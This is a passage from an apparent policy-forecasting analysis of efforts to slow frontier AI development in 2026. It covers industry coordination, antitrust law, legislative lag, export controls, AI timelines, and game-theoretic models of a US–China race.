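1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
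3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately and on its own. That step makes a company easier to monitor but does not slow it down. Only the second step does that, and it depends on the other companies and, for some forms of coordination, on government support.

On the same day, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). For optimists, this is strong evidence that there are few enough frontier companies for their leaders to talk to each other.

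Staff may have had some influence. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Jacob Coxon, a leading Anthropic researcher, had recently resigned and told the BBC there was "a strong chance that we could all die" at the current rate of progress. The article presents the executives' calls as following from Coxon's resignation, but Amodei's essay attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. John Strand, a security specialist whom TechRadar interviewed, had suspected that the calls were purely performative, but he came to think their sincerity hardly mattered because neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to slow down.

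### What an agreement would need

AI companies can agree with Amodei's essay much more easily than they can agree on terms for pacing development. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), published three days after the essay, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, listed three conditions for pacing to work. The industry has to agree on a standard for what counts as paced development, it has to settle how to check compliance, and the government has to want pacing to happen.

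The standard is harder to write than it sounds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest several rules that the US government could impose, and companies negotiating among themselves would face much the same choices:

| Rule | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies spend all their computing power on serving customers | A stopgap, since it also stops useful training |
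| Fixed shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | A rough proxy for danger that needs regular adjustment |
| Limit on using AI to build AI | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may do AI research | Auditors have to recognize when a model is doing AI research |
| Cap on risk | Less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | Assessors have to agree on a subjective number |

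Fixed shares would leave about 5% of a company's computing power for everything else, including training stronger models. To stop companies from passing off ordinary development as safety research, auditors would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. The cap on risk comes closest to what people care about, and Lifland and colleagues regard it as the ideal if governments could run it well. But it would be the easiest to argue over, and the example cap of 1% a month is not strict, since it adds up to a risk of about 11% over a year.

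Companies also have different interests in which rule is chosen. A developer with many paying customers could accept the 70% rule more easily than one that spends most of its computing power on research. A nine-month limit would most disadvantage whichever company has the best recent model. Leicht had not yet heard the rest of the industry engage much with the substance of Amodei's ideas. The executives may have agreed so quickly because they had not yet discussed the questions that would divide them.

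Leicht considers Amodei's embedded evaluators the most obvious way to check compliance, though government agencies or the companies themselves could also do it. His colleague Scott Singer cautions that the science of verification is still young.

The third condition was the furthest from being met. Leicht wants the government to remove legal barriers to coordination and then write the industry's consensus into law so that no company can defect. He observed that not every frontier developer had joined the consensus, and if even one major developer stays out, almost as much risk remains. Trump had rejected the idea, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. On this view, self-regulation could prepare the terms of a law, such as the one Amodei proposed in November, but it could not replace the law, because companies would still be free to defect.

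### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete, and a joint slowdown by AI companies looks much like such an agreement. As Felstead explains, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning that companies cannot defend them by showing they had good reasons. These include agreements to limit output, and a court could well see a promise not to develop or release products as one.

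The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Felstead illustrates this with a scheme devised by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until it is safe to resume. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and so little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. Firm promises, inspections and penalties for cheating would help make a pause hold, but they are also the best evidence in court of an illegal agreement.

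Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

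On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. According to Felstead's analysis, the case may depend on whether publicly endorsing a rival's essay amounts to an agreement.

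Uncertainty about antitrust law seems to have already limited cooperation between AI companies. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, but only those that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that antitrust concerns may be holding back work on unreleased models. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about attempts to copy their models, but were still unsure how much they could legally share.

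Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said he personally thought people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, since regulation can keep new competitors out (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, much more than Amodei's essay requested. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Some senators were more receptive, and earlier in the year had tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill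 (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

Critics outside government also doubted the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they want safety talks under a suitable structure. The need for an exemption is also disputed. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors about this in November, one of the answers offered was that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

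There are also ways to reduce the uncertainty without an exemption. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter giving its view of a planned collaboration. The department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead would like new guidelines to cover safety. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he considers this the least likely option in the near term.

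The obstacle does apply to a binding joint pause, but it does not excuse everything the companies have left undone. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin giving the public more confidence. Each company can let evaluators in, publish its thresholds and delay a model without any agreement with the others.

### What would change each side's mind

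Anthropic's planned restart in January is an early test of whether AI companies will restrain themselves. Optimists should become less confident if the company resumes on schedule without explaining what it achieved in the meantime, or if the embedded evaluators have less access than Amodei promised. They should lose more confidence if another company loosens its framework shortly before a model would have crossed a threshold, because that would repeat what pessimists think Anthropic did in February.

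Pessimists have already had to accept that companies will stop training for a while. To persuade them further, a company would have to hold back for many months while a rival released something better, or stop because an outside evaluator told it to. The strongest evidence would be a written standard that companies signed even though it burdened some of them more than others.

The antitrust dispute could help show whether the law or the companies' own incentives are preventing an agreement. If a court dismisses the subscribers' suit, or the Justice Department approves a specific plan, the companies will lose their best reason for not agreeing. A prompt agreement would then suggest that the law had been the obstacle and that the companies mainly needed reassurance about one another. If they still could not agree, the pessimists' account of the incentives would look right, and forecasters would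 have reason to put more hope in legislation.

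## Whether law can keep up with the technology

Under self-regulation, any company can break the shared rules, so most ways to make those rules effective require binding law. But legislatures work slowly, and the AI systems they are trying to regulate change every few months. Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the rules that govern it. "Pacing" alone means deliberately slowing AI, which is one proposed remedy for the problem.

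In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He grants that governments often have good reason to be slow, because they have grave powers and should rarely use them in haste.

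Legislators could shorten the lag by writing rules early, but they would then face the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early in its life, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, which makes it hard to change.

The European Union ran into the first half of the dilemma with its AI Act. The European Commission's draft, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators had to add such rules while negotiating the bill.

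According to Amodei, Anthropic faced the same difficulty in 2023 and 2024. The company suspected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Legislators could later use this evidence to write more precise rules. By 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, and he worried that governments' response was at least a year behind the technology.

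Governance optimists can see this as a sensible way through the dilemma, in which governments learn first and regulate afterwards. Pessimists can reply that when governments do decide to regulate, they will have to start the legislative process from the beginning.

### How long four laws took

The table shows how long four laws covering frontier developers took to come into force after being proposed. The last column compares that time with the pace of AI progress, using two estimates from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. In 2025, METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was a little over four months.

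| Law | Proposal | In force | Months | Doublings of task length in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 | 6–9 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 2–3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 3–5 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Early 2026 | January 2027 | About 12 | 2–3 |

The Illinois count starts from a time when Anthropic was supporting the bill, which became law in July 2026. For the RAISE Act, three to five doublings mean that the tasks AI can handle become roughly 9 to 35 times as long between the bill's introduction and the date it takes effect. A single model can raise the record abruptly. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took an expert 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's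 Mythos.

The length of the tasks AI can complete is a crude measure of how out of date a law is. A rule that names a particular test or amount of computing power can become obsolete in a year, but a duty to publish a safety framework applies equally well to weak and strong models. A better measure is whether a law still does what its supporters want when it takes effect. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic supported the bill in 2025, but before the law took effect, its CEO, Dario Amodei, was arguing that it was "time to go beyond transparency" and regulate AI models roughly as governments regulate aircraft.

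The American figures also make legislatures look faster than they are, because they leave out failed attempts. SB 53 followed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047, California's process took 23 months and produced a weaker law than the one first proposed.

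The EU's 39 months count only the time until the Act entered into force. Its rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and the Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were also due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, 79 months after it proposed the Act, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. The postponement matters less for frontier developers, whose main duties fall under the general-purpose rules, but it shows that governments can delay a law after passing it.

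In the United States, a national law could also override the state laws. This is called federal preemption, and it has been in dispute since 2025. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them. The White House and its allies in Congress renewed their effort to block the laws in June 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, wrote on 2 December that there had been no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay.

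Federal preemption of state AI laws could help if it set a strong standard for developers in every state, but a weak standard would wipe out rules that took years to pass. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Lotz adds that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing.

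### Faster routes than a statute

Governments can move much faster when they already have the power they need. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday it disabled both models for all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals. The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

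The department could act within days because Congress had given it power over exports years earlier, but that power suits AI models poorly. The order concerned foreign nationals, yet Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Restricting who can use a finished model also does not limit how fast its developer trains the next one. The episode is good evidence that the US government can act quickly, but the restriction lasted 18 days, so it is weak evidence that the government will keep one in place.

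Lifland and colleagues argue that even with little time to set it up, the government could require American companies to pace frontier development today, though preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. If they are right, the lag comes mostly from politics. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings that September as running into "political intransigence in Washington". The White House did respond within weeks of Amodei's first essay with an accord, signed on 29 September, in which the companies agreed to police themselves, but it could be arranged that quickly because it was voluntary.

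Courts are a third route, because judges can apply old laws to new technology without waiting for a legislature. Copyright has produced the most cases. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works to train AI. He is a lawyer and programmer who helped start this litigation, and he represents plaintiffs in eight of the cases. In one of the best-known, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued in August 2024 and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion about a year later. The payment was for pirated copies of books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the case did not stop companies from training models.

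Lawsuits are less suited to preventing a catastrophe. A plaintiff usually has to show an injury, which means waiting for the harm, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. The threat of a $10 billion judgment may make a developer careful, but a $10 trillion disaster would cost the company no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. A judge can issue an emergency order in days, but only if someone persuades the court that serious harm is likely. Lawsuits can also work against a slowdown, as in the subscribers' antitrust suit against four developers.

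### How timelines drive the disagreement

Whether a law that takes two years is slow depends on what happens in those two years. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's earlier median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

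The LEAP panel of experts expects a broader milestone much later. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Because these dates assume the milestone comes this century, the experts' overall chance by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

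These forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still take decades to do every other professional job at a reasonable price. But the AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is very different from the panel's forecast.

Suppose Congress takes up a bill in January 2027. Depending on which of the earlier laws it resembles, it would take effect at these dates:

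| Speed of the bill | In force | If AI can replace the best AI researchers in 2027 | If AI surpasses professionals in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (12 months) | January 2028 | Too late | 22 years early |
| RAISE Act (22 months) | November 2028 | Too late | 21 years early |
| EU AI Act (39 months) | April 2030 | Too late | 20 years early |

Congress could pass a bad law, watch it fail and replace it several times if AI advances only as fast as the panel expects. On the AI Futures Project's timeline, even a bill that moved as quickly as California's would arrive after AI research had begun to run without people. So part of the disagreement about law, like the difference between Alexander's and Kokotajlo's odds of a pause, is about how fast AI will advance.

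Some evidence suggests the panel's dates are too late. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. Mythos nearly reached both figures before the survey closed. But success on software tasks is weak evidence of ability in medicine or management, so this result counts more against late dates for automating AI research than against late dates for automating every profession. The AI Futures Project's forecast also warrants some caution, since its dates have recently moved by more than a year.

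A forecaster who finds both timelines plausible has a reason to want some legislation early. A law that gave a regulator standing powers would have little downside if AI progressed slowly, and if AI progressed quickly, the regulator could act in days, as the Commerce Department did in June.

### Whether society's own slowness gives law more time

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organizations change. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that in safety-critical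 fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

If this is right, the pacing problem is less severe than progress on benchmarks suggests. Regulators could watch hospitals, banks and courts adopt AI gradually and write rules as problems appeared, without having to match the speed of the laboratories. In many of these fields, existing rules would already be slowing adoption.

Kapoor and colleagues say existing institutions need serious reform. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to make society better at withstanding harm rather than rely on making every model safe. Amodei also sees problems with existing institutions. He notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval system, and he fears that these regulators will hold back AI's benefits. But he is much more worried that regulation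 of AI itself will be too weak.

The main objection to the bottleneck argument is that adoption is not slow inside AI companies. A hospital needs evidence, staff training and often official approval before it changes how it treats patients. A developer that has trained a better model can use it to work on the next one the same day, without asking or telling anyone outside the company. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by June, so adoption there was nearly complete. AI could therefore become far more capable before the rest of society had adjusted to the previous generation. Slow adoption also does not prevent some harms, because an AI can attack a computer network whose owner has not adopted AI.

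Kapoor and colleagues respond that AI may not be able to do AI research on its own. They take seriously the possibility that it can, and are testing it. In their first trials, agents built on frontier models carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, but expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do when it is not.

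Those results are evidence against full automation in the near future, but weaker evidence against a large speed-up. If people choose the questions and judge the findings while AI writes the code and runs the experiments, research can speed up even if no agent can publish a good paper unaided. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials with newer models. If agents begin to pass expert review in 2027, people who rely on the bottleneck argument should expect law to have much less time to keep up. If agents keep failing while their benchmark scores rise, the AI Futures Project should move its forecast dates later.

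### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

There are two ways to shrink the gap between law and technology: governments can make law faster or make the technology slower. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes using legislation to slow the technology. Frontier developers would have to:

- assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents
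- submit their models to testing by government agencies or by organizations that the government licenses
- admit the embedded evaluators he proposed in September
- wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones

The government could also block a release, a training run or the internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined procedure so that they are not arbitrary or secret. He still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

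The waiting period would make AI companies adopt new models with a lag, as other organizations already do. During the wait, a developer could study a new model before it began to influence the development of later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially without going back to Congress, so the slow legislative process would be needed only once.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the proposed wait but wants it to be longer. According to the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they generously assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A bill that took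 as long as SB 53 would miss that date by a year, and by then, according to the project's forecast, AI would probably have automated the research that the rule is meant to slow.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, without waiting for a law. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI was accelerating its own development, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The project's model suggests that Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Amodei is judging how far the delay sets the company back against its competitors, while Lifland is estimating how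 long it postpones dangerous capabilities.

Other companies also asked for regulation. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A risk assessment costs about the same whether a company earns $50 million or $50 billion, so it burdens the smaller company more. Sacks also said such a system could not work for the many small custom models businesses now use.

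The strength of this objection depends on whom the law covers. New York's revenue threshold of $500 million exempts nearly all startups, and a federal law aimed only at frontier developers could do the same. But safety advocates have long warned that small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Lawmakers can therefore avoid the costs Sacks describes only by leaving those dangers unregulated.

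A company seeking regulatory capture would also be expected to propose rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. The audits and assessments partly fit that pattern, because Anthropic already does much of this work. The waiting period fits it poorly, because it would restrict the leading company most, and Anthropic is often in the lead. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, is suspicious of Amodei for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning it decide how to slow it down. His criticism supports having legislators write the rules themselves, whereas Sacks prefers fewer rules. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks describes the alarm about AI as "a panic" and leaves safety to the developers, so narrowing the bill would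 probably not win him over.

### Passing a law and enforcing it

Forecasters who expect legislation must also judge whether anyone will enforce it. Only 5% of CFR's respondents expected national institutions to keep pace with AI.

One weakness of the RAISE Act is its low penalties. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, according to The Paypers. The law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so that fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. A developer that expected to lose more than $1 million by reporting an incident would have little financial reason to report it, though it might still fear for its reputation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which is at least 15 times as much for any company the RAISE Act covers.

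Regulators also have to find out about violations, and under a transparency law they know mainly what companies choose to tell them. California therefore protects whistleblowers, and Illinois will require annual independent audits, but not until 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audit requirement as the first in any state. A waiting period would be even harder to police, because inspectors would have to recognize when a company's newest model was doing AI research.

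Even a well-informed regulator would have to decide which risks are unacceptable, and there is no agreed method for measuring them. Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable for now. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, because he thinks companies cannot be trusted to weigh the public's interests against their own.

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, after which forecasters can begin to see how those states enforce them. Pessimists should become more hopeful if a state catches a frontier developer hiding an incident and makes the developer change its behaviour within months. Optimists should lose confidence if journalists or leaks reveal violations and the states do nothing, or if Congress replaces the state laws with a weaker national standard. A federal law that gave an agency standing power to delay or block dangerous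 models would be stronger evidence for the optimists than another disclosure requirement, because officials could respond to the next dangerous model without waiting for Congress.

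## Whether rival states have reason to slow down together

A national law binds only one country's developers. If the United States slowed its companies down while China did not slow its own, the American lead could disappear. American AI executives cite competition from China as a key reason for their hurry, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Effective shared rules therefore depend on whether the two governments would gain more by slowing down together than by racing.

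### When pausing pays

Suppose the United States and China can each either pause or race. The table gives illustrative payoffs to the United States for each outcome, and China faces the same choice with the same payoffs.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US pauses | 4 | 0 |
| The US races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Both governments would rather pause together than race together. It is unclear how much a country gains by racing while the other one pauses.

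If racing alone is worth 5, the two states face the same prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw among the AI companies. Each does better by racing, whether the other slows down (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0), so both race and end up with 2.

If racing alone is worth only 3, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. If China pauses with probability *q*, pausing is worth 4*q* to the United States and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pausing is therefore better when *q* is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both sides pausing and both sides racing are stable outcomes, because neither side gains by switching alone.

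As with the companies, reassuring each state about the other, as inspections might, can end a race in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Two experts could therefore agree about the character of both governments and still disagree about a deal, because one values winning alone at 5, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, and the other values it at 3, which makes it a stag hunt.

That value depends largely on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose winning alone is worth 5 if the winner keeps control of its AI and 0 if not. If the chance of losing control is *d*, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *d*), which drops below 4 once *d* passes 20% and reaches 3 at 40%. Alexander's 20% estimate of the risk of catastrophe is exactly on the boundary. ABC News reports that a top safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" in the next decade at 10%. At 10%,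 racing alone is worth 4.5 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

However, this calculation treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction is worth −20, a 10% risk of it cuts the value of racing alone to 2.5, and the game becomes a stag hunt. So the argument is about both how likely a disaster is and how much worse it would be than a Chinese or American victory.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, even for governments that care only about national security. In their example, the United States considers losing control of AI and a decisive Chinese military advantage equally bad. It believes that if it does not build superintelligence, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and cause one of those two outcomes. The United States should then build superintelligence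 only if doing so would bring the combined risk of the two outcomes below 20%. This conclusion depends heavily on the 20% estimate, because an official who is 90% sure that China will go ahead could use the same reasoning to argue for racing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how a single game changes as the danger grows. In its simplest version, each side always develops AI safely or always unsafely. Two safe developers get 59 each. An unsafe developer gets 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, but only if it avoids disaster. A safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. The stable outcomes depend on the maximum risk of disaster:

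| Risk of disaster | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 51.5% | Both develop unsafely |
| From about 51.5% to 92.1% | Both develop safely, or both unsafely |
| Above about 92.1% | Both develop safely |

The thresholds are high because the prize for beating a safe rival is about twice what two safe developers get. With a smaller prize, cooperation would be possible at a lower risk, so the percentages are weak evidence about the real world. But they show that enough danger can make safety the best choice even for a government that does not trust its rival at all.

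In the example so far, each government chooses only once. If they choose again every year, a pause can last even when racing alone is worth 5. Suppose each side promises to race forever if the other cheats. A cheater gets 5 this year and 2 every year after, while a government that keeps the deal gets 4 every year. Keeping the deal is better for any government that values next year's payoff more than a third as much as this year's, as nearly all would.

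The threat of punishing a cheater in later years can deter cheating only if one year of cheating is not enough to win the AI race, since otherwise the punishment would come too late. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) gives a general condition under which such threats can sustain cooperation. Dasdan also argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if certain conditions on the payoffs hold. Computer-checked proofs support the paper's theorems, but no proof can show that the United States and China face payoffs that meet those conditions.

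### What the racing model leaves out

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to transform the world, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, a team with capability *c* that chooses safety level *s* scores *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance of avoiding disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams, so losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

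Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.3 ahead. To overtake it, the second team would have to accept a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, the second team can win with a safety level, and so a payoff, just under *s* − 0.3, or it can let the leader win and expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It will let the leader win as long as *s* is no higher than 0.3 ÷ *e*. The safest level the leader can choose without losing therefore depends on enmity:

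| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

More teams increase the danger because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average advantage over the runner-up is 0.33 with two teams but 0.17 with five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other. A leader who discovers that a rival is close behind has a new reason to cut corners. If the model is right, sharing information between the United States and China could increase the danger unless they also agree on limits.

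The teams in this model make one choice and cannot negotiate, inspect each other or punish cheating. They also gain nothing by waiting, because safety research does not advance in the model. The model is a good explanation of why an unrestrained race is dangerous, but it cannot show that rivals will fail to agree, because it includes no way for them to do so.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to Amodei's September call for pacing, adds time to the analysis. In its model, two developers continually choose how fast to advance while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are each stable. Pacing becomes more likely if safety research goes faster, the danger is greater or the developers are more patient.

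*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has two results that should worry optimists. In its model, developers who are level with each other pause if their systems are only somewhat beyond the safe level, but race if they are far beyond it, so a slowdown that starts late may not hold. Developers may also race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. The paper also cites Fudenberg and Koh's finding, from a similar model, that pacing is harder to sustain when developers can hide their capabilities.

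*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes more bleakly that fear of coming second makes rivals race however large the catastrophe might be. Because a shared catastrophe would hurt both countries whoever caused it, it counts equally against going first and letting the rival go first, so it doesn't affect a government's choice between them. This reasoning is sound if the rival is certain to go ahead and would be about as careless, but not if one country's restraint makes the other more likely to wait, which is what an agreement is meant to achieve.

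### What the United States and China did in 2026

President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In July, Xi called for shared AI governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. But when leaders of American companies called for pacing AI development in September, Beijing dismissed the idea. Trump was no keener and told reporters in Ireland that month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

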